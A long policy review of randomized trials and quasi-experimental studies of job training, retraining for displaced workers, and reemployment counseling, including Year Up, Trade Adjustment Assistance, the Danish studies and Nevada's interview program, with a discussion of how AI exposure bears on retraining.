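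That joint analysis matters because most of the individual trials were too small to settle the question. The San Diego program's results, for example, were compatible with anything from a loss of about $500 a year to a gain of about $2,800.

Most of the new credentials were for entry-level work. Many people trained as certified nursing assistants, which can take as little as four weeks. Four of the five evaluations of health care programs found that more people went to work in health care, but hardly any found that more people were employed overall, so most of the change was a move from one low-paid job to another. In San Diego, new nursing assistants typically earned $11 to $12 an hour, while the median wage in the control group was about $14, so using the credential would have meant a pay cut for many people there.

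Only 3 percent of people who finished nursing assistant training through HPOG went on to train as licensed practical or registered nurses within 15 months of joining the study, although in career pathways theory the first job leads to the next course. Training for those two nursing jobs takes one to four years, and few programs helped people pay for it or encouraged them to enroll.

*Impacts of 10 PACE and HPOG 1.0 Occupational Training Programs* (Juras, Gardiner and colleagues, 2022) found that after six years all ten programs had increased credentials, but still only Year Up had increased earnings. One reason the report gives is that the control group often got the same training, and in many programs both groups took the same courses at the same colleges. Most programs added less than a month of full-time study to what people would have done anyway. The results are therefore good evidence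 that helping people enroll in courses they could already take does little for their pay, but weak evidence that training has no value.

### TechHire and the Strengthening Working Families Initiative

In 2016 the US Department of Labor awarded 53 grants under two programs, TechHire and the Strengthening Working Families Initiative (SWFI). Both were meant to help people with barriers to training qualify for skilled jobs in IT, health care and advanced manufacturing, so that employers would need fewer foreign workers on temporary visas. TechHire mainly served young adults, while SWFI served parents who needed childcare.

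Gasper, Baier and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Programs*, report a trial of five of the programs with 952 people. About 43 percent of those offered a place completed training, compared with 21 percent of the control group, and 34 percent earned a credential, compared with 15 percent. In the second year, those offered a place earned $18,699 on average and the control group earned $17,997, a difference of about $700 that could easily be due to chance.

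It could also be real. In WorkAdvance, a trial almost three times as large, the typical error from chance was about $600 a year, so here it would be around $1,000. A trial of this size would often fail to detect an ordinary gain of $1,000, though it should have detected a gain like Year Up's. The pandemic also began during most participants' second year, just as they were looking for work.

The programs' staff had already seen problems. Much of the training led to entry-level jobs, and employers were less involved than intended under the grants. Among people who had trouble finding work in their chosen field, over 70 percent blamed a lack of experience, and staff at all five sites agreed that employers preferred experienced applicants to new graduates. Year Up's internship gives people six months of work experience.

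### The dispute over QUEST and Year Up

Even the successful programs have received mixed reviews. In November 2021, the What Works Clearinghouse, a US Department of Education service that rates research on education programs, published reviews of Project QUEST and Year Up. It found that QUEST helped people earn college credits and industry credentials but had a negative effect on degrees and no effect on earnings. It found that Year Up raised earnings in the short term but had no discernible effect in the medium term.

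In a reply for Brookings, Harry Holzer accepted some of the statistical corrections, such as wider margins of error, but objected to the clearinghouse's rules. The clearinghouse dismissed results that had between a 5 and 10 percent probability of arising by chance. For QUEST, it counted earnings only in years three, five and seven, ignoring gains in the years between and afterward. It also left out several reports from 2021, including the eleven-year results for QUEST and the five-year results for Year Up.

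Holzer was right about Year Up. The clearinghouse based its short-term rating on nearly 2,000 people, but its medium-term earnings rating on 135 people from an earlier, smaller trial. The clearinghouse's review of that trial, *Sustained gains* (2022), gives the design its top grade because few people dropped out. But Year Up let members of the control group reapply after ten months, and about 30 percent of them joined the program in the second and third years. The medium-term comparison therefore included Year Up participants on both sides, so it was bound to show a smaller gain. The seven-year results from the larger trial have since removed most of the doubt.

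The QUEST dispute is harder to settle. Holzer's complaint about arbitrary years is fair, but relaxing the threshold for statistical significance after seeing the results is a poor remedy, especially for a small trial. Two of the four studies the clearinghouse reviewed were of Capital IDEA and the Valley Initiative for Development and Advancement (VIDA), two other Texas programs modeled on QUEST. Including them makes the rating a better guide to what another city should expect from copying QUEST than to what happened in San Antonio.

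VIDA was also one of the nine PACE programs. It paid tuition and required full-time study and weekly counseling. After three years, it had raised the share of people with a longer college credential by 11 percentage points but had not raised earnings. Holzer wrote that the extra credentials "almost certainly" meant higher earnings would follow, as they had at QUEST. A year later, the six-year results showed no earnings gain.

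### Why copying is hard

Some of the disappointment with copies was predictable. People copy the programs with the best trial results, and the best result in any group is usually partly luck, so even faithful copies will tend to do worse. This concern is strongest for QUEST, which has had one small trial, and weakest for Per Scholas, which repeated its result, and Year Up, whose gain appeared in eight cities.

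Many copies lacked parts of the original model, most often a close relationship with employers. An earlier attempt to reproduce the successful Center for Employment Training set up its model at 12 sites. Only four, all established organizations, managed to follow it closely. The other eight struggled to find job openings for their trainees and had little or no effect on earnings.

Building these relationships takes years, and most of the federal grants lasted four or five. Juras and Buron point out that an employer has little reason to help design a course that may soon close. Some HPOG programs avoided longer courses because the grant might end before students finished.

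Funding also affects what a program tries to achieve. Year Up depends on fees from employers, who will stop paying if the interns perform poorly, so it has to teach what employers want and turn away applicants who might not cope. HPOG programs had to meet enrollment targets, which gave them little reason to pay for anyone's second course. The law behind the grants also barred stipends, so few participants could afford to study full-time for long.

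A public agency that adopted Year Up's admission rate might get better results, but it would turn away most of the people it exists to help. The HPOG programs admitted roughly 90 percent of eligible applicants because their purpose was to serve poor adults broadly. Bloom and Miller, whom Katz and colleagues cite, suggest sending applicants who are turned away to youth programs or subsidized jobs first, so that they can qualify later.

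Some newer programs did succeed. A program that trained people for well-paid factory jobs in Illinois raised the share who earned a certificate by 55 percentage points and second-year earnings by 28 percent. That nearly matches the results of an older manufacturing program in Milwaukee, run by employers and unions. Towards Employment and Madison Strategies essentially built new programs for WorkAdvance, and both had positive estimates, though much smaller and less certain than Per Scholas's. So a new organization can make the approach work, at least when the jobs pay well and the control group can't easily get the same training elsewhere.

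None of these trials tested online teaching. Per Scholas and Year Up moved their courses and support online during the pandemic. Katz and colleagues ask whether remote versions work as well as classrooms, and whether they would let the programs grow faster and more cheaply.

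## Does retraining work for people who lose an established job?

Most people in the trials described so far were low earners, and many were young. Workers who lose an established job have more earnings to recover, and few randomized trials have enrolled them. The best studies of this group use situations where something close to chance decided who got training. Their results are more encouraging than those of ordinary training, at least for long courses that lead to a different kind of work.

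### What a layoff costs

Between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026). By January 2026, about two-thirds were working again. Of those who went from one full-time job to another, 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent in the survey two years earlier.

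Comparing old pay with new pay understates what laid-off workers lose, because people who keep their jobs get raises in the meantime. *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used Pennsylvania earnings records to compare long-serving workers who left shrinking firms in the early 1980s with workers who stayed at one employer. People who lost their jobs at the end of 1981 had averaged $21,868 a year from 1974 to 1979 and earned $19,759 in 1986, a drop of about $2,100. Over the same period, the workers who kept their jobs gained about $3,100. The total loss was therefore about $5,200 a year, nearly a quarter of former pay. Even people who found work in the same industry had large losses.

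The true average loss could be higher or lower. The estimate excludes about a quarter of the displaced workers because they never reappeared in the state's records, and including them would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points. But many people who avoid a mass layoff still change employers at some point, so comparing displaced workers only with people who stayed at one employer for 12 years overstates the loss.

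In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) found that workers displaced in Washington State during the Great Recession earned 16 percent less after five years. In the first year, nearly all of the loss came from working fewer hours, but by the fifth year 55 percent came from lower hourly pay. Only about a tenth of the loss came from leaving firms that paid everyone well. They conclude that most of the rest came from losing skills specific to the old job or a good fit with the old employer. A course can teach new skills, but replacing 15 years of knowledge about how one company works takes a long time.

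Losses vary widely around these averages. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement*, followed workers from every firm that closed in West Germany between 2000 and 2005. The most common loss over five years totaled three months' pay, and about a quarter of workers came out ahead. A minority with very large losses raised the average loss. People of similar age and education who had held the same job at the same firm often had very different outcomes, so a program can't easily identify at the start who will need it.

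Time out of work seems to matter a great deal. *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses* (Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025) found that workers with little or no joblessness after a mass layoff had no earnings loss on average, while those with a long gap had large, lasting losses. Taking a full-time course means a long gap. If the gap itself lowers earnings, training has to make up for a loss it partly causes. But people with poor job prospects also stay jobless longer, and if that explains the losses, the course isn't adding to them.

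### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs because of imports. It paid for training and gave people extra months of income support while they studied. Laid-off workers had to petition the government, and an investigator decided whether imports were the cause.

Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compares workers whose petitions for retraining help went to different investigators. Some investigators approved far more petitions than others, even within one industry, and cases were assigned almost at random, so similar workers got help or didn't depending on their investigator. In 20 years of earnings data, workers who got help this way earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although they gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training. They were also more likely to change industries and to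 move to places with better jobs.

That gain averages $5,000 a year, about half the yearly loss in the Pennsylvania study after adjusting for inflation. The yearly gain shrank over the decade, except in states where training lasted longer. Hyman's method measures the effect on borderline cases, those a strict investigator would have rejected and a lenient one approved, so the effect on clear-cut cases could be different.

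The Labor Department's national evaluation came to a much bleaker conclusion. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants with unemployment insurance claimants with similar backgrounds. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's history of the program, reports that after four years participants had nearly caught up with the comparison group in employment and earnings, but hadn't made up for the time they had spent out of work. It also reports the evaluators' estimate that the program had a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant.

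Much of the disagreement comes from timing. The evaluation followed people for four years, so someone who spent two years in a course had only two left to benefit, and those fell during the Great Recession. Hyman followed people for ten years. The comparison groups also differ. The evaluators could match claimants on age and past pay but not on how their job search was going. People tend to enroll in a long course after failing to find a decent job, so this would make training look worse than it was. Hyman's study is the stronger guide to the program's long-run effect because his comparison doesn't depend on who chose to enroll.

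The program also offered wage insurance, which was cheaper and required no training. From 2009, workers over 50 who took a lower-paid job could get part of the difference in cash, up to $10,000. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit and found that wage insurance raised total earnings by $18,000 over four years and returned more to the government than it cost. It got people back to work sooner, although the employment gain faded after two years. Wage insurance may be a better offer than training for older workers with few years left to recoup the cost of a course.

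The program reached few of the people it was meant for. In its first six years, officials approved none of the 26 petitions they received. Imports from China eliminated as many as 2 million U.S. jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but the program covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Congress let it lapse in 2022.

### Danish studies

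Denmark spends far more than the United States on retraining and keeps detailed records on everyone, so economists can run a similar test there. Danish job centers assign unemployed people to caseworkers more or less at random, and some caseworkers send many more people to classroom courses than others. In *What Works for the Unemployed?* (2023), Anders Humlum, Jakob Munch and Mette Rasmussen used these differences to estimate the effect of training. Being sent to classroom training raised employment by about 25 percent two years after the job loss.

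The gain came from people who finished their courses, not from people who rushed into work to avoid them. Training also helped people change occupations, and it helped most when companies were moving their jobs abroad. An ordinary statistical comparison of trainees with other unemployed people made training look much less effective, because trainees had poorer prospects in ways the data didn't capture. The national evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance may well have had the same problem.

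In *Changing Tracks* (2023), Humlum, Munch and Pernille Plato studied Danish workers who lost the physical ability to do their jobs after accidents at work. Some of them enrolled in bachelor's degrees that built on their experience. A builder, for example, might study construction management. Eligibility for those degrees depended partly on earlier vocational training, so the economists could separate the effect of the degree from the effect of wanting one. Injured workers who retrained ended up earning 25 percent more than before the accident, while similar workers who didn't retrain tended to end up on disability benefits or in worse manual jobs. The public got back about four times what it spent.

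Neither result would transfer directly to the United States. Danish students pay no tuition, and the injured workers got years of financial support while they studied. They were also moving from manual to office work, which usually pays more. The accident study is still the best evidence that adults with long careers can learn a new occupation well enough to earn more than they did before, but the workers needed a degree to do it, and most American programs pay for a few months of training.

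### Which college courses paid

In *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (2005), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan linked the college transcripts of people who lost jobs in Washington State in the early 1990s to their earnings records. A year's worth of credits raised long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women.

Earnings gains depended more on the subject studied than on the time spent. A year of technical vocational courses, or of academic math and science, raised earnings by about 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women. Less technical courses had little or no effect on earnings.

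If a worker's pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000, a 14 percent raise from technical courses would add $6,300, about two-fifths of the loss. An average course would recover about a quarter of the loss, and a less technical one almost nothing. But the students chose their own courses. People who sign up for electronics or statistics are probably better at math to begin with, so steering everyone into those courses would produce smaller gains. Someone who struggles with the prerequisites may never finish.

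### Two readings of the same federal records

Two recent papers use the records that states send to the Labor Department about everyone WIOA serves. They appear to contradict each other.

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, asked whether training helps people whose old occupations involve tasks that AI could do. They matched each trainee to a similar person who got only job-search help. Trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,000 a quarter more than their matches before 2020, and about $3,000 more by 2022–2024. (Another version of the revised abstract, which gives the data as 1.9 million periods of training, puts the figures at $900 and $2,900.)

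The first version, from August 2025, used 1.6 million periods of training, and its data ended a year earlier. It reported a single average gain of $1,470 a quarter for the whole period and found that trainees aiming for AI-intensive jobs gained 29 percent less. It attributed the strong recent results to a tight labor market, in which employers had to consider applicants they would normally reject. The revision attributes them mainly to trainees' moves into occupations less exposed to AI. The explanation matters for policy because gains that depend on a hiring boom would disappear in a wave of layoffs.

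In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Julian Jacobs and Jordan Canedy used a different measure of success, an index that gives half its weight to the change in a person's pay and half to whether the new job involves fewer routine tasks. The median participant scored 0.01, where 0 means no change and 1 is the best possible score. About 27 percent went back to the same occupation, and 45 percent to the same industry.

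| | Hyman and colleagues | Jacobs and Canedy |
|---|---|---|
| Who they studied | People who took training | Everyone who got staff help, about 5 percent of whom trained |
| Compared with | Similar people who got only job-search help | The same people before the program |
| Safer work means | Less exposure to AI | Fewer routine tasks |
| Main finding | Large gains in pay, rising over time | Little movement to safer work |

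The findings are mostly compatible. Roughly 95 percent of the people in Jacobs and Canedy's data never trained, so it's no surprise that few moved to less routine work. Among those who did train, 39 percent moved to work with less routine thinking, compared with 22 percent of those who didn't. That difference looks fairly large, though Jacobs and Canedy call it a slight increase.

The two papers also differ on which jobs are safe. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), which interviewed one of Hyman's co-authors, the trainees most exposed to AI were often customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, and the least exposed were manual workers such as movers and packagers. A cashier who becomes a packager has moved to a job less exposed to AI, but because packing boxes is repetitive, the move could count as no progress on Jacobs and Canedy's measure. They based their measure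 on routine work because computers and machines were replacing it during the years they studied, while AI had barely started to.

A gain of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, about twelve times the average effect of being offered training in randomized trials and more than Year Up achieved. The trials' averages include people who never attended, which explains part of the gap. It can't explain most of it, so the estimate from the matched comparison probably includes the effects of something besides training.

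People who get training may be more motivated than those who don't, and the records don't measure motivation. Caseworkers decide who gets training, which Hyman and colleagues argue makes selection partly random. But selection may be less random if caseworkers pick the applicants they expect to succeed. The Danish design would settle this, but it can't be used here because the federal records don't identify the caseworkers.

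Another possible explanation is mean reversion, the recovery from a temporary earnings dip. Hyman and colleagues show that trainees and their matches had similar earnings in the three quarters before they enrolled, which is reassuring, but the records go back no further. Suppose Ana and Beth each earned $6,000 a quarter over that time. Ana always earns about that much, but Beth normally earns $10,000 and her employer had cut her hours. Beth trains and returns to $10,000, while Ana gets job-search help and stays at $6,000. Comparing them would make training appear to raise earnings by $4,000 a quarter, even though Beth would have recovered without it.

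Mean reversion probably inflates the pay gains in Jacobs and Canedy's data too. Over three-quarters of the trainees earned more afterward, but they had started with much lower pay than other participants, about half as much in 2023.

The matched study also has gaps. Its records don't cover the time trainees spend in the program, so its estimates leave out the pay people gave up while training. The estimates also stop three quarters after people leave. Because states often fail to record occupations, the first version of the study could use only about 108,000 of its 1.6 million periods of training.

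If these biases stayed the same size from year to year, the rise from $1,000 to $3,000 would be real even though both figures were too high. But the pandemic changed who enrolled and who was hiring. The comparison group may also have done worse. Jacobs and Canedy's index, which mostly reflects people who didn't train, fell sharply in 2022 and 2023, and a gain estimated by matching grows when the comparison group does badly. The study is good evidence that people from AI-exposed jobs benefit from training about as much as other trainees do, but weak evidence about the size of that benefit.

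### Mid-career professionals

These studies include hardly any lawyers, analysts or programmers, the people the phrase "AI-exposed workers" suggests. The trainees in the first version of Hyman and colleagues' paper had earned about $40,000 a year in 2010 dollars, and the paper ends with a call for research on white-collar workers. Trade Adjustment Assistance mostly served factory workers and didn't admit service workers until 2009.

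Some researchers expect professionals to manage without much help. Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (2026) counts 37.1 million workers in highly exposed jobs. It estimates that 26.5 million of them are in occupations where workers are generally well placed to change jobs, judging by their savings, age, skills and local opportunities. Another 6.1 million are in occupations where workers are not well placed to do so. These are mainly clerical and administrative workers, and 86 percent are women. Existing retraining studies are most informative about people like these 6.1 million.

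Recent data give some reason to doubt that professionals are safe. In January 2026, 65.3 percent of displaced managers and professionals were working again, the same share as among displaced production and transport workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. About one in five people who had lost professional jobs was unemployed, more than in the previous survey. These figures don't show what the new jobs paid, and professionals may have held out longer for a good offer.

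Retraining is also harder for experienced office workers. A nursing assistant who becomes a registered nurse moves up, but a laid-off marketing manager who did the same would spend years in school and might still earn less than before. The most successful retraining in this section, the Danish degrees for injured workers, moved people from manual jobs into the kind of office work that AI now threatens. No study has measured what happens when large numbers of experienced office workers have to change occupations, and training can't ensure that there would be enough good jobs for them.

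## Do counseling and job-search help do better than training?

Most people who get staff help under WIOA never take a course. They get counseling and job-search assistance, which cost far less than training. Several large trials have found that this help raises earnings at least as much as an ordinary offer of training. But in most states the gains are small, and they come partly from the threat of losing benefits.

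### The WIA Gold Standard trial

The best comparison tested counseling and training in the same randomized trial, which the Labor Department called the WIA Gold Standard Evaluation. Mathematica Policy Research's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports the results. The researchers chose local areas at random from 487 that together served almost everyone in the WIA program. Of the 30 areas they first picked, 26 took part, along with two replacements. These results are a better guide to the whole country than those of the earlier Job Training Partnership Act trial, which relied on agencies that volunteered.

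Between November 2011 and April 2013, the 28 areas enrolled more than 35,000 jobseekers and randomly assigned them to three groups. People in the core group could use a job center's computers, listings and other basic services with little or no staff help. People in the counseling group could also get what the law called intensive services, mainly one-on-one help from staff, along with skills assessments and workshops. The full-service group could get all of this and also apply for training money. The limits on the first two groups lasted 15 months.

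| | Core | Counseling | Full service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained within 30 months, whoever paid | 34% | 41% | 50% |
| Extra one-on-one help, compared with core | | 27 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Extra earnings over 30 months, compared with core (survey) | | $7,100 | $3,400 |

In the survey, the counseling group earned 20 percent more than the core group. Administrative records covering 36 months showed a smaller gain of about $3,300, or 7 percent. The survey counted more kinds of work, such as self-employment, but it relied on people's memories and not everyone answered. The records covered the whole sample, so the smaller figure is safer to use. Even at that figure, the net benefit to society was about $3,000 for each person offered counseling. Counseling would have paid for itself even if the gains had stopped when the follow-up ended.

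It is hard to see how 27 minutes of extra help could be worth $3,300, but the 27 minutes is an average that includes people who got no help, so some people got much more. Counselors may also have influenced what people did next. People in the counseling group were more likely to earn a credential, even though the program wouldn't pay for their courses, and those who trained were more likely to choose a vocational course. Some of the apparent effect of counseling may therefore come from better-chosen training.

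Access to training money added no detectable gain. By the end of the follow-up, the full-service group was earning about as much as the counseling group. Over the whole period it had earned somewhat less, though the difference could be due to chance. By the evaluators' best estimate, the training money was a net loss for both customers and taxpayers, mainly because people gave up earnings while they were in class. This result is harder to dismiss than the 15-month one the Heritage Foundation cited, because the typical trainee finished about eight months after the lottery, leaving nearly two years for a gain to appear.

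The comparison is weak because many people in the counseling group trained anyway, using their own money or other funding, so the share who trained was only 9 percentage points higher in the full-service group. If each additional person who trained gained a hypothetical $3,000 a year, the average gain across the full-service group would be only $270 a year, too small for this trial to detect. The trial therefore can't show that the courses were worthless, but it does suggest that much of the money replaced other funding. WIA paid for training for 31 percent of the full-service group but raised enrollment by only 9 points, so perhaps seven in ten of those trainees would have found a course without it.

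Only about two in five people who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it, and about one in five trainees dropped out. Funding was also at its lowest in more than a decade, and many areas ran out of training money. The U.S. Department of Labor (2018) cautions that a stronger economy or a larger budget might have changed the trial's results.

### Interviews that people have to attend

The people in that trial had asked for help. States also require some people who draw unemployment insurance to attend an interview, under a federal program that began in 2005 as Reemployment and Eligibility Assessment (REA) and is now called Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment (RESEA).

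Nevada ran the most successful version. In 2009 it randomly chose about 15 percent of eligible claimants each week and sent them a letter calling them to a meeting. There, a staff member checked that the person was looking for work, helped with a search plan and a résumé, and suggested employers with suitable vacancies. People who missed the meeting without a good reason lost their benefits.

The meeting cost about $290 per person. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Nevada's Reemployment and Eligibility Assessment Program* (2023) describes two trials. In the 2009 trial of nearly 33,000 claimants, those selected for the meeting earned $2,988 (18 percent) more than the control group over 18 months. The later trial enrolled about 91,000 people in 2014 and 2015, when jobs were easier to find. Those selected earned $13,234 (13 percent) more over five years, and were still earning about $2,000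 more in the fifth year. In both trials, the state saved more in benefits than it spent on the meetings. Arnold Ventures helped fund the second trial, but the earnings figures come from state records that cover everyone in it.

*Long-Term and Heterogeneous Effects of Job-Search Assistance* (Manoli, Michaelides and Patel, 2018) followed people from the 2009 trial through tax records for eight years. The gains in employment shrank over time but did not disappear, and people selected for the program were also more likely to keep their homes. The researchers used causal forests, a machine-learning method that estimates how an effect differs between kinds of people. They estimated that the program reduced long-term employment for roughly 40 percent of the sample, with the largest losses among people with high employment rates. One possible reason is that counselors encourage everyone to search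 more widely. That helps someone from a declining industry, but someone with skills in demand may take a worse job than they would have found by waiting.

Other states have had much weaker results. In a trial of nearly 300,000 claimants in Indiana, New York, Washington and Wisconsin, earnings rose by $465 in the first year and $199 in the second, according to Abt Global's *Reemployment and Eligibility Assessment Program Cuts Time*. Arnold Ventures reports that the second-year gain was small enough to be due to chance. One proposed explanation is that Nevada did the eligibility check and the counseling in one session, while other states typically sent people to a different office for counseling, which they often never received.

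Rhode Island's results cast doubt on that explanation, because one counselor also did both jobs there in one meeting, usually online. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* covers 23,549 people who claimed benefits between February 2022 and September 2023. Those selected earned $1,153 (3.5 percent) more a year, with a margin of error from $166 to $2,141, and were 1.5 percentage points more likely to be back in work. The earnings gain is well below Nevada's, so Nevada must have had some other advantage. A deep recession can't be the whole explanation, because the second Nevada trial took place during a recovery.

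Rhode Island's gain doesn't show up in the raw figures, where both groups earned about $33,000. The state could interview only about 150 people a week, so a claimant's chance of selection depended on how many others applied that week. Weeks when a larger share were selected tended to have lower-earning claimants, which pulled down the selected group's average. The researchers corrected for this by comparing people only with others from the same week. They criticize several earlier studies, including Manoli and colleagues' analysis of Nevada, for not doing so, but Arnold Ventures considers the adjustments in both Nevada trials adequate. The main analysis of the second Nevada trial adjusted for the week and still found a 13 percent gain, so this flaw probably doesn't explain Nevada's results.

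### Help or pressure?

A mandatory interview gives people advice, but it also gives them a reason to leave benefits before the appointment. In Rhode Island, about 31 percent of the people selected never attended. Some had found work, and others may have searched harder because of the letter calling them in. The researchers calculated a larger effect for people who completed the program, but did not rely on it because the letter probably had an effect of its own.

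The four-state trial tried to separate the effect of requiring people to attend a meeting from the effect of the help they got there. Klerman and Saunders (2020), in *REA Impact Study Briefs*, conclude that most of the impact came from enforcing the requirement, some came from the help, and little came from checking whether people were searching hard enough. Abt Global's *Evaluating the Reemployment and Eligibility Assessment Program (REA)* adds that only about half of the fall in the number of people on benefits came from more people working. The other half came from people who were neither drawing benefits nor working, so a program can save the government money by leaving some people poorer.

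In Nevada, the counseling seems to have mattered more than the pressure to take a job. Mueser and Michaelides (2015), in *Are Reemployment Services Effective?*, found that many people left benefits before their meeting, either to avoid it or because they didn't qualify. But people also kept leaving at a faster rate after they had met every requirement, when the state could no longer pressure them. In the second trial, people selected collected $457 less in benefits in the first year but earned about $2,800 a year more for four years. Pressure to take a job a little sooner is unlikely to produce a gain that large for that long.

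Requiring people to search for work can also help them find it. The Rhode Island study cites a 1986–87 experiment in Washington State in which dropping the search requirement led to lower employment later. In November 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor proposed a rule, *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026), that would make people complete five job-search activities a week to keep their benefits. It would also stop states from giving people a warning first. The four-state trial gives little reason to expect much from the rule, since checking people's searches did so little there. But the trial checked them in a review at one meeting, which is much weaker than a weekly quota.

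Hardly anyone may come to counseling unless it is required. Rhode Island's control group could ask for the same counseling, and 5 of its 11,849 members did. Many probably didn't know about the offer, since they got no letter. Even so, any coaching service, human or automated, that waits for unemployed people to find it may also reach very few.

### Online buddies

A Dutch trial tested help without pressure. For *Online Buddies for Job Seekers* (2026), De Koning, Muller and colleagues worked with the national employment service to build a website that connected unemployed people with "buddies", volunteers who had recently found work in a new occupation. The service wrote to about 11,000 people looking for jobs in 31 occupations with poor prospects. Of the 713 who were interested, half were chosen at random to get access. The main analysis covers the 524 who had no work at all at the start,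 whose average age was 48.

People could read the profiles of up to seven buddies and ask up to three of them to connect, then talk by chat or phone. The site also had a video of nine people describing how they changed occupations. Only 53 percent of those invited created an account, and 19 percent found a buddy.

For the first year, the two groups did about equally well. Between 13 and 18 months after the invitation, those with access were 6 percentage points more likely to have a job than the control group, whose employment rate was 52 percent, and earned €226 a month more. All of the benefit seems to have gone to people who had been out of work for more than 17 weeks. They earned over €5,000 more across the 18 months than similar people in the control group, while the effect on everyone else was close to zero. The researchers planned this comparison in advance, which makes it more credible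 than a pattern they noticed afterward.

People with access didn't send more applications or become more motivated, but they kept considering about as many occupations as before, while the control group narrowed its search. Among the 55 people who found jobs and answered a survey about them, 86 percent of those with access had changed occupation, compared with 65 percent of the control group. That fits the idea that buddies kept people open to a change, but the sample is tiny.

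The main result is also uncertain. With about 260 people in each group, chance would typically produce a gap of about four percentage points in any one month. And if the whole effect came from the 49 people who found a buddy, each match would have raised the chance of having a job by more than 30 percentage points, which is implausible for a few online conversations. Either the video and the profiles helped people who never talked to a buddy, or the true effect is smaller. The idea is worth testing in a much larger trial, especially because the buddies were unpaid and the running costs are low.

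### Which parts need a person?

None of these trials compared human counselors with software, so the evidence is indirect. In the four-state trial, the letter with a deadline mattered most, and sending it doesn't require a counselor. Software can now also do much of what happened in the meetings, such as reviewing résumés, finding vacancies and practicing interviews. Automated advice can help in unexpected ways. In *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026), pessimistic jobseekers largely ignored the occupations an online service suggested, but they sent more unsolicited applications and their prospects improved.

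A human helper may matter more when a jobseeker has to decide whether to give up on an occupation. Buddies could describe a change they had made themselves, which software can't do, although a video of real people might partly substitute. De Koning and colleagues also suggest that jobseekers may be less open with caseworkers because caseworkers supervise them. An AI coach would have the same problem if the agency running it also decided whether to stop people's benefits.

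Developers would also have to be careful about whom the software tells to search more widely. If Manoli and colleagues are right, the same advice helped some people in Nevada and harmed others. Their evidence is uncertain, since the same statistical method produced a positive estimate of the effect on wages for everyone in Rhode Island. But a bad rule in a state's software could affect every claimant, rather than just one counselor's clients.

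More time with a good counselor might be worth paying for. Klerman, Saunders and colleagues (2020) write in *Evaluation of Impacts of the Reemployment and Eligibility Assessment (REA) Program* that more intensive help might raise earnings further, but that their trial can't show whether it would. If AI took over the routine parts of the interview, counselors would have time to give that help, and a state could test its effect without hiring more staff.

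### Cost and durability

Training costs about 45 times as much as Nevada's interview and on average brings a smaller gain. The dollar figures below come from different years, so small differences between them mean little.

| Program | Cost per person | Earnings gain per person offered | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada interviews, 2014–15 | $290 | About $2,800 a year | Still $2,000 in year five |
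| Rhode Island interviews | About $255 | $1,153 a year | Steady for at least five quarters |
| Average training offer | $13,000 | About $1,000 a year | Employment gain shrinks after year two |
| Year Up | $28,290 | $8,251 in year seven | At least seven years |

Nevada is an exception among interview programs, as Year Up is among training programs, so the four-state trial is a more cautious guide to what a typical state would get. At Nevada's cost per person, $13,000 would pay for interviews with about 45 people. If each earned $465 more in the first year, as people did in the four states, their combined gain would be about $21,000. One person offered ordinary training would need about 20 years to gain that much.

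Jobseekers care about the gain per person, however, and for most of them a few hundred dollars doesn't change much. In the studies Card and colleagues collected, the employment gain from training grew after the first year, while the gain from job-search assistance stayed small. Counseling can't qualify a former office clerk to be a nurse. It mostly helps people get jobs they can already do, and some of those jobs might otherwise have gone to other jobseekers, an effect neither Nevada trial measured. At the end of the WIA trial, 20 percent of the counseling group had no job, and their household incomes averaged only about $30,000 a year.

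## Why are the gains usually small, and which causes could AI remove?

Most programs raise pay only a little partly because they spend little on each person. An average gain of $1,000 a year for $13,000 of spending is a yield of about 7.7 percent, which is ordinary for education. LaLonde and Sullivan, who helped measure displaced workers' losses, cite an estimate of about 7 percent for society's return on public schooling. But at a 7.7 percent yield, restoring $10,000 a year of lost pay would take about $130,000 of training per person.

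### How far the money goes

The economist James Heckman used the same reasoning against the Clinton administration's training plans in *Assessing Clinton's Program on Job Training, Workfare, and Education in the Workplace* (1993). He considered 10 percent a reasonable average yearly return on spending to build skills, so raising yearly pay by a given amount costs ten times that amount. Returning male high school dropouts to their 1979 pay would have cost $284 billion, while the administration had set aside about $16.5 billion for training of every kind. Heckman called this reasoning the "iron law" of investment and applied it to displaced workers too.

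The rule depends on generous assumptions. It assumes the gain is permanent, but if a $1,000 annual gain stops after 20 years, the return on $13,000 falls from 7.7 percent to about 4.5 percent. It also assumes that the last $1,000 spent on a person does as much good as the first, and that everyone gets the average return. Heckman noted that returns might fall as programs reach people who are harder to train.

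LaLonde (2003), in an earlier survey also called *Employment and Training Programs*, likewise concluded that gains are small because the investment is small. In 1997 the main federal program spent about $3,000 per participant, much less than a year of school costs. Displaced workers who end up in lower-paying jobs lose far more, about $220,000 on average over the rest of their working lives, according to the Hamilton Project (2016), a policy group at Brookings.

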